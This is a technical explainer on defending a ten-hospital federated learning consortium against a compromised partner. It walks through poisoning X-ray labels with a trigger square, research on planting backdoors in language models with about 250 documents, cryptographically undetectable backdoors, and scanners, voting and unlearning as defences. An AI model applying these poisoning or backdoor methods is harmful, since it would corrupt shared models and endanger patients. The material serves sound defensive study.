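An intruder who has copied Hospital G's signing key, but controls nothing else there, can sign any update but can't obtain a report from the hospital's processor. The coordinator still needs to check that the report comes from a chip on its approved list. Otherwise, the intruder could run the approved program on their own server, with their own data, and send a genuine report.

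The intruder also can't prove that they trained on X-rays they don't have. If they also stole the registered X-rays, they could produce a valid proof, but only for the update that honest training on those X-rays would give. Registration is the weak point, because if the hospital signs each new root with the same key, the intruder could register their own dataset and then prove that they trained on it correctly. The coordinator should confirm every new root through a separate channel, such as the phone call that protects enrolment.

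If the intruder replaces the training software, the signature remains valid because the hospital's system signs whatever the new program produces. Attestation reveals the wrong program only if the intruder replaced it before it loaded. A proof of training works in either case because it checks the computed numbers, whichever program produced them. A replacement program could pass only by producing the same update as the approved one, which would not harm the shared model, although the program might still copy patients' records.

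The signature check catches an altered update only if the intruder changes it after signing. An attestation report that covers only the program would be genuine but wouldn't reveal the alteration, because the approved program did run before the intruder discarded its result. The "yes" under proof of training applies only to a complete proof. A coordinator that repeats a random sample of the training steps will probably miss a single alteration unless the sample always includes the last step.

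An intruder who subverts the attestation hardware, perhaps with an extracted attestation key or through a software flaw, can replace the software or alter the update and still send a valid report. If the manufacturer already knows of the flaw, the firmware status in the report may show that the machine lacks the fix. A zero-knowledge proof would still expose the false update because it doesn't depend on the chip. But such proofs are currently too slow for most full-sized models, so a coordinator whose attestation fails would usually have only anomaly screening left.

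### Poisoned data with valid evidence

Suppose that before Hospital G registers its archive in January, the intruder adds a small bright square to 250 X-rays of pneumonia patients and labels them healthy. In round 12, the hospital's server loads the approved program and trains on exactly the registered data. The TEE reports the right measurement, the proof of training is valid, the update is within the norm bound, and the hospital signs it with its own key. All of this evidence is accurate, but it describes a process that began after the labels were changed.

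If an intruder changes a partner's training data, attestation and proof can reveal the change only if it happens after registration, because the data then no longer match the registered root. Screening may also miss it, since poisoned training data changed the updates only subtly in Dao and colleagues' tests.

Verified training would still be very useful if poisoned data could do much less damage than a crafted update. An attacker who controls the software can send any update that bad data would produce, but one who can only alter the data, such as an X-ray archive, might have no way to produce the update they want.

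### Turning a hostile update into a dataset

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) compares data poisoning with "gradient attacks", in which a partner reports whatever gradient it likes. It proves that, for some simple models, an attacker who can only poison data is almost as powerful as one who can report any gradient.

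Their theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each partner $n$ keeps its own local model $\theta_n$ and all partners share a global model $\rho$. Training looks for the models that minimise

$$\sum_{n} L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \sum_{n} R(\rho, \theta_n).$$

The first sum measures how badly each local model fits its partner's data $D_n$. The second penalises local models for being far from the global one, for example with $R = \lambda\|\rho - \theta_n\|^2$. As $\lambda$ grows, the local models move closer together and the method becomes ordinary federated learning.

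Let $s$ be the hostile partner and $\theta^\dagger$ the global model it wants. The theorem states that the following two conditions are equivalent:

- Partner $s$ has a gradient attack that settles down over time and makes the global model converge to $\theta^\dagger$.
- For every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a dataset $D_s$ with which honest training gives a global model within distance $\varepsilon$ of $\theta^\dagger$.

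It rests on four main assumptions:

1. Each loss $L_n$ is convex, which means that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
2. The learning rate, or step size, is constant.
3. The false gradients converge to a fixed value instead of changing for ever.
4. A partner that supplies enough honest data will get a local model as close as it likes to the one those data describe, whatever the other partners send. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this "local PAC* learning" and prove that it holds for linear and logistic regression.

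The theorem also covers only certain penalties, including the squared one above.

#### How the argument works

The proof goes from gradients to data through a third kind of attack, in which the hostile partner keeps reporting one fixed local model.

The false gradients eventually settle at some value. The coordinator accepts only gradients that some local model could have produced, so some fixed model gives almost the same gradient. If the compromised partner reports this model throughout training, the global model ends up in almost the same place as it would with the false gradients.

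The attacker then uses the fixed model to label many examples. By the fourth assumption, honest training on these examples produces a local model very close to the fixed one. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that such a small difference in one local model changes the global model only slightly.

Replacing data poisoning with a direct gradient attack is easier than the reverse. If a poisoned dataset leads to a particular local model, the attacker could skip the training, report that model and send the corresponding gradients.

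For a single parameter, the argument is simple arithmetic. With the squared penalty, the best global model is the average of the local ones. Suppose the nine honest hospitals' local models all equal 1, and these hospitals have so much data that the global model barely affects their local models. To bring the average to 0, Hospital G's local model must be −9, because $(9 \cdot 1 - 9)/10 = 0$. If the model predicts $y = wx$, the intruder can fill the archive with examples that follow $y = -9x$, and the hospital's approved software will then learn a value close to −9 on its own.

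#### What it takes in practice

The theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists but doesn't limit its size. For linear regression with the squared penalty, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single example is enough, but the size of its input must grow in proportion to the number of partners, so a basic outlier check could find it. The attacker can use inputs of ordinary size instead, but then the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of partners.

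In another test of the attack, on handwritten digits, one attacker faced ten honest partners with 6,000 images each. The attacker tried to make the model classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. About 2,000 poisoned images were effective against the honest partners' 60,000.

The test used the squared penalty, under which a partner's pull on the global model grows with the distance between that model and the partner's local model. In a related test, the gradient attack failed when the researchers used the unsquared distance, which caps every partner's pull at the same level. This is consistent with the theorem, because the cap restricts gradient attacks and poisoned data alike. In the one-parameter example, it would keep a local model of −9 from dragging the average to 0. Limiting each partner's influence can therefore help even when all the evidence about its training is valid.

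The two kinds of attack are equivalent, so limits on resisting one also apply to the other. If one partner in ten is hostile, no method can guarantee that the global model's distance from the honest average stays below one ninth of the largest disagreement between two honest partners. Verifying how everyone trained therefore doesn't remove the limits that honest disagreement places on robust training.

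Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a partner who poisons data can even hand over the whole dataset and prove that it did every computation as expected.

Deep neural networks don't satisfy the fourth assumption. Swapping two neurons, for example, changes the list of parameters but not the function they compute, so no single set of parameters is the right one. The theory still applies approximately if the partners train only the network's last layer and keep the others fixed. Hospitals that adapt a pretrained image model this way would nearly meet the theorem's conditions, provided the intruder could create images with the required internal representation.

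### From simple models to neural networks

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested whether poisoned data could imitate a gradient attack on a full neural network. They aimed to make the model useless (an availability attack). At each training step, they calculated a harmful gradient, then searched for images that would produce a gradient as similar to it as possible.

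There may be no images that produce the exact gradient an attacker wants. A colour image in the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so a few images can't produce every gradient. Even so, poisoned images that made up 1% of each batch ruined training in three of four runs. All of the poisoned images had valid pixel values and one of the ten normal labels.

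This is a worst case because the simulated attacker had extensive access:

- They knew the model's current parameters at every step, the rule for updating them and the rule for combining gradients.
- They had their own sample of data from the same source as the training set.
- They could add newly designed images at every step.

They didn't see the honest examples in the current batch.

An intruder who controlled Hospital G's server would have much of this access. They would receive the shared model each round, could watch the hospital's own copy train, and would have plenty of genuine X-rays. But a registered dataset would stop them from adding new images at every step. They would have to choose the poisoned images before they knew the parameters, or wait until the next registration. Bouaziz and colleagues leave for future work the study of attackers who have fewer opportunities to design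 poisons.

The result also depended on the training method. Poisoned images made three of the four training runs fail with plain gradient descent, but the attack didn't succeed with Adam, a common method that rescales each step. With 1% poisoned images, the best accuracy under Adam was about 66%, compared with 67% without an attack. With 20%, it fell to between 61% and 63%, and training took 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach its best result instead of four. Crafted gradients that made up 1% of the total cut accuracy under Adam to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories.

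Multi-Krum, which averages the updates closest to their neighbours, gave only partial protection. When 1% of the images were poisoned, it rejected all the gradients from a crude attack but accepted about 92% of those from an attack designed to stay within the normal range of honest gradients. When 5% were poisoned, the subtler attack sharply reduced accuracy.

Restricting the poisoned images to slightly altered real ones weakened the attack, and saving the best version of the model during training limited the damage. A different type of network, the vision transformer, was also vulnerable, but the attack needed more poisoned images and was less successful.

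The experiments show that data poisoning can sometimes be as destructive as a crafted update, but not that it is as powerful for neural networks in general. A coordinator therefore can't assume that correct training on a small amount of bad data is harmless.

### How few examples can plant a backdoor?

A backdoor may need far less access than an availability attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tests whether an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of documents. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers, was the largest experiment at the time on poisoning the initial training of language models.

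They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how unlikely the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

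The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. Seeing over twenty times more clean text did not protect the larger models.

The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already trained model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

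#### What this means for joint training

A consortium may be vulnerable to a backdoor even when each member supplies only a small share of the data. Hospital G might hold enough poisoned X-rays to plant one, even if they were a tiny fraction of all the hospitals' X-rays.

The number 250 doesn't carry over directly. Souly and colleagues trained each model in one place, so every poisoned document acted on the final model. At Hospital G, the poisoned X-rays change only the hospital's own copy, and the coordinator gives that copy's update a weight of one tenth. The honest hospitals also keep training on clean data. In the language-model tests, further clean training gradually weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had planted it.

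But Hospital G takes part in every round, so its software can train on the same poisoned images each time. Dao and colleagues' federated tests showed that repeated attacks can succeed even when updates are averaged, but their attackers poisoned 20 of every 64 examples, a much larger share. Neither study shows how many X-rays an intruder would need to poison at one hospital out of ten.

Producing gibberish is a simple task, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviour would need more examples. They also didn't test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant.

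A small number of poisoned examples is hard to find by spot checks. Suppose 250 of Hospital G's 40,000 registered X-rays carry false labels and an auditor compares fifty random ones with the radiologists' reports. The chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{40{,}000}\right)^{50} \approx 27\%.$$

The auditor would have to check about 480 to raise this to 95%. Even a thorough label audit might miss some attacks. Bouaziz and colleagues cite work on poisoned images that look legitimate to the people who label them.

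### Backdoors that no test can detect

A coordinator that can't recognise poisoned data may not be able to find the backdoor in the finished model either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this can be infeasible. Their attacker is a company that trains an entire model for a customer and keeps a secret key, which lets it slightly change any input so that the model gives a different answer.

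Here, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such backdoors differently depending on whether customers can only query the model or can read its parameters.

For the first kind of customer, they add a routine to an existing model that treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible digital signature, then checks whether the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally on them. When the signature is valid, the routine changes the model's answer. The attacker can sign inputs with a secret key, but nobody else can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. This construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions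 that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Almost all of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

Someone who reads the parameters might notice the extra routine. The second construction hides the backdoor even from this person, but it works only for networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers and whose training adjusts only the next layer. The attacker replaces the random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern. To tell the two sets apart, a customer would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible, involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues build a similar backdoor for another simple network. Hiding it relies on the assumed hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

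#### Proofs must cover the random numbers

In the second construction, the attacker uses the agreed data and runs the agreed algorithm correctly, falsifying only the random numbers. A proof of training that lets the trainer choose those numbers would therefore be valid for the backdoored model.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, or the trainer could prove that it drew them correctly. Several servers could also generate the numbers together, which would work if at least one was honest. The hospitals' coordinator could use the first method by sending the random seed that already fixes each hospital's training batches. If the hospitals didn't trust the coordinator, they could generate the seed together.

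Rizzini and colleagues cite undetectable backdoors as a reason to collect evidence during training instead of relying on tests of the finished model. That is a good argument, but the evidence must also cover the source of the random numbers.

The result doesn't show that Hospital G could plant such a backdoor, because the attacker in these proofs produces the whole model. Hospital G supplies one update in ten, and the other hospitals continue to change the model. A ready-made model that the hospitals use as their starting point is a more direct concern, since its supplier controlled all of its training. Goldwasser and colleagues show that most natural versions of their signature backdoor survive further training by gradient descent.

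### Why poisoned labels can't hide a backdoor as well

An intruder who can only poison data has less control than the company in these proofs. Goldwasser and colleagues already suspected that data poisoning would leave detectable traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result about working out the trigger.

Kaneko considers a secret rule that decides which inputs activate the backdoor. The attacker trains a model to follow the rule by running a training program on examples labelled according to it. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's program can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work.

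Experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker used 10,000 of these lists as triggers. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction was 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both accuracies were about 50%, no better than guessing.

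The result holds only if the defender can read the whole model and has a representative set of inputs, labelled by whether they activate the backdoor. The proof also assumes that the secret rule affects only the labels, so it doesn't cover poisoned images that the attacker has optimised for the trigger, as Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker did for a different purpose.

The main difficulty is obtaining the labelled examples. In one test, Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and then observed how the model responded. This approach reconstructed triggers that required up to eight text strings to appear together, though more complex triggers needed more examples. With ten strings, it usually failed to reconstruct the trigger within the limit of 10,000 examples.

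Reconstructing a trigger is also different from noticing that a backdoor exists. If the hospitals had no reason to suspect Hospital G, they wouldn't know to look for the bright square. Once someone did suspect it, the hospital's registered archive might provide examples of the square. An auditor could separate the X-rays with false labels from the rest and train a model to recognise what those X-rays had in common. The commitment would ensure that the intruder hadn't replaced the archive with a clean one.

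### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands without seeing the germs.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose it works modulo 100 and somebody wants to know 37 + 45. Instead of asking directly, they pick a random number, such as 80, and make three requests:

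1. 37 + 80, which gives 17.
2. 45 − 80, which gives 65.
3. 17 + 65, which gives 82, the correct answer.

Taken alone, each request is random, so it has about a 15% chance of getting a wrong answer. All three answers are right more than half the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong.

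Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to machine-learning models that are accurate on average but may contain a backdoor. Some of their methods produce a complete cleaned model, while others take less computation but correct only one answer at a time. The user doesn't need to see the model's parameters.

The method needs a known mathematical relationship between the answer to one question and the answers to several random ones. The proofs therefore require the correct answers to closely follow certain kinds of functions, including linear functions, polynomials and a class of yes-or-no functions that contains shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of such a relationship for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods may work for real models in future.

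The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors suggested a simpler defence, which adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. This can cancel a trigger that changes the input by less than the noise does. But according to the 2024 paper, an attacker can prevent this by also corrupting the answers for all nearby inputs. Stronger noise might also hide signs of disease in X-rays.

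### Does verified training prevent poisoning?

In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) make the broad claim that zero-knowledge proofs can solve the main trust problems in federated learning. To deal with fake or low-quality data, they suggest that partners commit to their data and prove that they trained on it, which they describe as ensuring the "Integrity and Accuracy of the Training Data".

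Such a proof ensures integrity but not accuracy, because it would be just as valid if the intruder, rather than Hospital G's radiologists, had written the labels.

In Wang and colleagues' own system, the server also trains a reference model on a small, clean dataset, and each partner proves how similar its model is to this reference. This comparison might catch some poisoned data, but the protection comes from the server's clean dataset, as in FLTrust. The proof only prevents the partner from misreporting the similarity.

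Verified training still makes an attack considerably harder. The intruder can no longer send random numbers, reuse last month's update or multiply a hostile one by ten. They have to find X-rays that produce the desired effect under the agreed procedure, and Bouaziz and colleagues' results with the Adam optimizer suggest that this can be a serious obstacle. If the hospital has to register its data first, the intruder must also choose the poisoned images in advance and leave them where an auditor might find them.

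How much this helps depends on what the intruder wants. An intruder trying to make the shared model useless would probably find it much harder. But a backdoor needs only a limited change in behaviour, and a modest number of examples may be enough to teach it. An intruder who can already edit Hospital G's image archive could plant a backdoor without touching the training server, so even much faster proofs of training wouldn't stop them.

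For this attack, the hospitals would probably gain more from checking labels than from proving every training step. At the speeds reported for Kaizen, proving one pass through 40,000 X-rays would take weeks and wouldn't reveal any false labels. If 250 of the labels were false, comparing the labels on 480 X-rays with the original diagnoses would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the intruder hadn't changed the diagnoses as well.

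## How can the harm from a compromised partner be limited and undone?

An intruder who poisons Hospital G's X-rays before registration can pass every admission check, so the hospitals also need measures that help after a hostile update has reached the shared model.

### Caps on influence

The simplest measure is to cap each partner's weight in the average. The ten hospitals already have a cap, because each counts for a tenth, but a consortium that weights partners by how much data they hold may need to add one. If one hospital held 55% of the X-rays and the other nine held 5% each, an intruder at the large hospital would control more than half of every average. A 20% cap would reduce the intruder's share to a fifth and raise the other nine to about 9% each, but the model would learn less from the largest collection of X-rays.

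A cap on weight in the average should apply to the combined weight of all the partners that one break-in could reach. If the same company runs the servers of Hospitals G, H and I, an intruder at that company controls three tenths of the average even though each hospital is within its own limit. The consortium could treat the three as one partner when it sets the weights.

Together with norm clipping, a cap limits how far one partner can directly move the model in a round. Leaving hospitals out of some rounds adds only limited protection. If the coordinator picks five of the ten each time, Hospital G takes part in half the rounds but has a weight of one fifth in each, so its average influence is the same as if all ten took part every time. But the gaps give the honest hospitals a chance to weaken a backdoor before Hospital G can renew it.

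### Noise

The coordinator can also add random noise to the combined update, which blurs the effect of any single contribution. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard developed to protect personal data, measures how much. A training procedure $M$ meets the standard if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible models, where $D$ and $D'$ differ only in whether one partner took part. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give a stronger guarantee.

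Let $S$ be the set of models that miss pneumonia when a white square appears. Suppose training without Hospital G would produce such a model 2% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, Hospital G can raise this to at most 5.4%, whatever it sends. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Gu, Li and Xiong (2021) point out in *PRECAD* that noise added by the partners can make poisoning easier, because a hostile partner leaves out its own noise while the honest partners' noise makes their updates less precise. If ten partners each add as much noise as a server would, the total noise is also about 3.2 times as large as the server's would be. In PRECAD, each partner splits its update into secret shares for two servers that must not collude. The servers jointly check that the update is within the norm bound, then add noise to the sum of the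 updates.

With so few partners, the noise needed to hide a whole hospital's participation can overwhelm the averaged update. The noise on each parameter of the sum must be comparable to $C$, the length of the longest permitted update. If its standard deviation equals $C$ and the model has a million parameters, the noise in the average of ten updates has a total length of about $100C$, while the honest average is no longer than $C$. With 10,000 phones, the noise in the average would be only about $0.1C$. Gu and colleagues mainly aim to protect individual patients' records, which requires less noise. That amount may still weaken a backdoor, but it gives a much weaker guarantee against a whole hospital.

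### Letting separate models vote

The hospitals could each train their own model and let the models vote on every prediction instead of averaging, as Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) propose in *SafeNet*. Hospital G would then control only one vote, even if it submitted a completely malicious model.

Suppose eight of the ten models read an X-ray as pneumonia and two don't. Each compromised hospital can switch at most one vote, which reduces the lead by two. Two switches leave a result of 6 to 4, and a third produces a tie. If $c_1$ is the number of votes for the leading answer and $c_2$ the number for the runner-up, the prediction can withstand

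$$t = \left\lceil \frac{c_1 - c_2}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

compromised hospitals. A unanimous vote can withstand four, 9 to 1 three, 8 to 2 two and 7 to 3 one. A vote of 6 to 4 can't withstand any.

The calculation also works when an attacker may already control some of the hospitals. If the vote is 8 to 2 and the attacker controls at most two hospitals, the answer is the same as it would have been with ten honest models. It can still be wrong, because honest models also make mistakes.

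Certified accuracy is the share of test images on which the vote is both correct and decisive enough to withstand a given number of attackers. Chaudhari and colleagues tested ten owners on CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs. Each owner trained only the last layer of a shared, pretrained network:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One owner's model | 54.0% |
| One model trained on everyone's data | 65% |
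| Vote, no compromised owners | 62.8% |
| Vote, certified against one compromised owner | 51.9% |
| Vote, certified against two | 39.8% |

Voting lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points when everyone was honest. The certified figures are lower bounds for an attacker who can choose a different victim for each image, so a real attack would probably do less damage. But the accuracy guaranteed with one compromised owner is slightly below the average an owner achieved by training alone.

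The results were better on an easier set of clothing images. One poisoned owner out of ten planted a backdoor that worked every time in a jointly trained model but never in the vote. Both methods were about 84% accurate on ordinary images. The guarantee against that backdoor held for up to four poisoned owners. With one poisoned owner, an attack on specific images that were already hard for the models to classify succeeded 32% of the time.

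Voting has a serious drawback for Hospital A, which treats most of the patients with a rare lung disease. If only its model has learned to recognise the disease, the other nine will outvote it. Chaudhari and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the owners' data became less alike. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the pretrained model all the owners start from.

#### Larger groups

Hospitals with little data could train in groups instead. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, propose two versions. In one, each partner belongs to a single group, so one compromised partner can spoil only one vote. In the other, groups overlap. If there are $n$ partners and the system trains a model for every possible group of $k$, a prediction withstands $m$ compromised partners when

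$$p_1 - p_2 > 2 - 2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the vote for the two leading answers. The fraction on the right is the share of groups without a compromised member.

For ten hospitals and one intruder, the formula gives these requirements:

| Hospitals per group | Models in total | Models that include Hospital G | Smallest safe vote |
|---|---|---|---|
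| 1 | 10 | 1 | 7 to 3 |
| 2 | 45 | 9 | 32 to 13 |
| 3 | 120 | 36 | 97 to 23 |
| 4 | 210 | 84 | 190 to 20 |
| 5 | 252 | 126 | none |

Using pairs would give each model twice as much data and raise the required majority only from 70% to 71%, but every hospital would have to help train nine models instead of one. With groups of five, Hospital G would belong to half the groups and could turn even a unanimous vote into a tie.

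Cao and colleagues obtained their strongest results with many more partners. They divided 1,000 partners, 100 of them malicious, into 500 groups and certified 81% accuracy on handwritten digits when all the partners had similar data. With dissimilar data, the best figure was 74%. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) had earlier certified 88% with 20 malicious partners out of 1,000. With a single averaged model, one malicious partner is enough to reduce the certified accuracy to zero.

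Using more groups lets the system tolerate more attackers but lowers its accuracy when there is no attack, because each model learns from fewer partners. Training needn't take longer, since a partner can belong to just one group, but the system has to store all the models and run each one for every prediction. Chaudhari and colleagues reduce this overhead by running the shared layers once and only the final layers separately.

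A vote also requires a fixed list of answers. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to systems that choose a number, such as a steering angle. They take the geometric median of the models' outputs, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. They prove that attackers who control fewer than half the groups can move this point only a limited distance.

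### Staged release

Hospitals that prefer one averaged model can test each new version before doctors use it. The coordinator sends the new version to the hospitals, which compare it with the current one on X-rays that Hospital G didn't supply.

An overall score can hide new errors in a candidate model. Suppose the current version misses 200 of 2,000 pneumonia cases and the candidate misses 190. The candidate may have found 60 cases that the current version missed, but missed 50 that the current version found. Radiologists should look at those 50. If most of them came from the same make of scanner, an attacker may have used that scanner's images as a trigger, or the model may have got worse for an innocent reason. Either would justify delaying the release.

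If the coordinator can read the updates, it can also construct the model that the round would have produced without Hospital G:

$$w_{t+1}^{-G} = w_t + \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k \ne G}\Delta_k.$$

This requires no further training. Comparing the two models on the same test images shows the effect of Hospital G's latest update, but not of its earlier ones, which are already part of $w_t$.

The hospitals could then run the candidate in the background for a few weeks while doctors see only the current version's results. If somebody submits an X-ray with a white square, the candidate may output "no pneumonia" while the current version detects the disease, and the disagreement could expose the backdoor. An attacker could avoid detection by waiting until after the release to submit such an image. The comparison would also fail if the current version already contained the backdoor, so the hospitals should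 also compare the candidate with a much older version.

### Backdoor scanners

Ordinary test images don't contain the attacker's trigger, so researchers have built scanners that look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner for language models, tries to get the model to reproduce memorised training examples, looks for text that recurs in them, and tests that text as a possible trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of raising no false alarms on them.

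The method also depends on the trigger appearing in the text that the model produces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this premise on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 randomly generated texts related to the backdoor, and even that text wouldn't have activated it.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender can read the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean model for comparison and no knowledge of the trigger. Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. Instead, these methods found general-purpose jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety training.

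A simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they caused the harmful behaviour. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates. A real defender couldn't be sure the list included it. Testing every pair of tokens from that list would mean trying about 576 million candidates. Some of the benchmark's backdoors also respond to a writing style or a subject instead of fixed words. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although an unusual weakness to jailbreaks can be a warning sign.

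Other scanners look for statistical traces in the parameters. The test in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor in the study. In its original form, it also flagged two clean models that had been trained with a quarter of the usual step size, and the paper recommends a normalised version instead. For one family of models, the threshold was based on a single clean model. A consortium would need clean models trained in the same way as its own to set a reliable threshold.

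Image scanners show how quickly a defence can become outdated:

- On backdoors in object-detection systems that respond to a whole scene, an earlier scanner was right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The new method in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) averaged about 96% in two of the settings.
- *EntropyScan* (2026) reports a recall of 97.3% on 96 backdoored models that process both images and text, with no false alarms on 96 clean ones. An older method found none of the models poisoned with one of the attacks.

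Both new methods come from researchers who knew which attacks they would test against. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, concludes that defences need to overlap and describes detection and removal as still difficult.

The ten hospitals have some advantages over a defender who receives an unknown model, because they have earlier versions to compare theirs with and the archives of the nine honest hospitals. But averaging may make Hospital G's backdoor weaker than those in the benchmarks, and Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that detection depends heavily on how intensively the attacker poisoned the model. A clean scan is therefore a poor reason to release a model that has failed another test.

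### After the break-in comes to light

Suppose Hospital G discovers the intruder in round 200. The response could go as follows:

1. The coordinator blocks Hospital G's key and stops the release of new versions. Doctors return to a version from before the suspected break-in, or stop using the model if there isn't one.
2. Hospital G copies its server logs, registered archives and stored updates before anyone rebuilds the machines.
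3. The coordinator uses the signed log to list every round in which it accepted an update under Hospital G's key.
4. Investigators estimate when the intruder first had access, and the coordinator restores the model from the start of the first suspect round.
5. The other nine hospitals continue training from there. Hospital G can rejoin with new keys, rebuilt machines and an audited dataset.

The fourth step is the hardest, because the signatures don't show who was using the key. The registered archives can help. If Hospital G trained on the data it registered, and its April archive has correct labels but its July archive has 250 false ones, the false labels can't have affected training before the July registration. But an intruder who also controlled the training server could have sent hostile updates much earlier. If investigators can't establish a date, the hospitals should treat every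 round since Hospital G joined as suspect.

Sometimes the hospitals discover the harm without knowing who caused it. *UTrace* (2024) belongs to a line of research on tracing poisoning attacks to their source, including when participants keep their data private.

The coordinator can restore an earlier model only if it has kept one. Storing 200 versions of a 130-gigabyte model, the size of the largest one at the US national laboratories, would take 26 terabytes, and storing every update from ten partners would take another 260 terabytes. For an adapter with 65,536 numbers, the same number of updates would take about half a gigabyte.

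Restoring a model doesn't undo decisions doctors have already made with it. If the backdoor made the model miss pneumonia, the hospitals should review the X-rays it classified as healthy while the suspect versions were in use.

### Retraining or removing the influence

Subtracting everything that Hospital G contributed does not reliably repair the model, because the honest hospitals' later updates may already have partly corrected the damage. Suppose a parameter starts at its best value, 1. In one round the nine honest hospitals send 0 and Hospital G sends −10, so the average update is −1 and the parameter falls to 0. In the next round the honest hospitals each send 0.5 to repair the damage and Hospital G sends 0, raising the parameter to 0.45. Hospital G's total contribution to the average was −1. Subtracting it raises the parameter to 1.45, so the parameter goes from 0.55 too low to 0.45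 too high.

Retraining from a clean version avoids this problem, but it discards everything the honest hospitals have contributed since. Researchers have therefore developed approximate methods, known as federated unlearning. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their method, FAUN, with three others and with full retraining. Six of 20 partners had planted a backdoor, triggered by a small white square, in a model that recognizes handwritten digits. Before recovery, the backdoor worked 99.8% of the time and the model was 97.8% accurate on ordinary images.

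| Method | Time (seconds) | Remaining backdoor success (%) | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 406 | 0.3 | 97.8 |
| FAUN | 124 | 0.5 | 97.3 |
| Crab | 338 | 0.8 | 93.7 |
| FedEraser | 490 | 1.1 | 91.8 |
| FedRecover | 744 | 0.5 | 90.4 |

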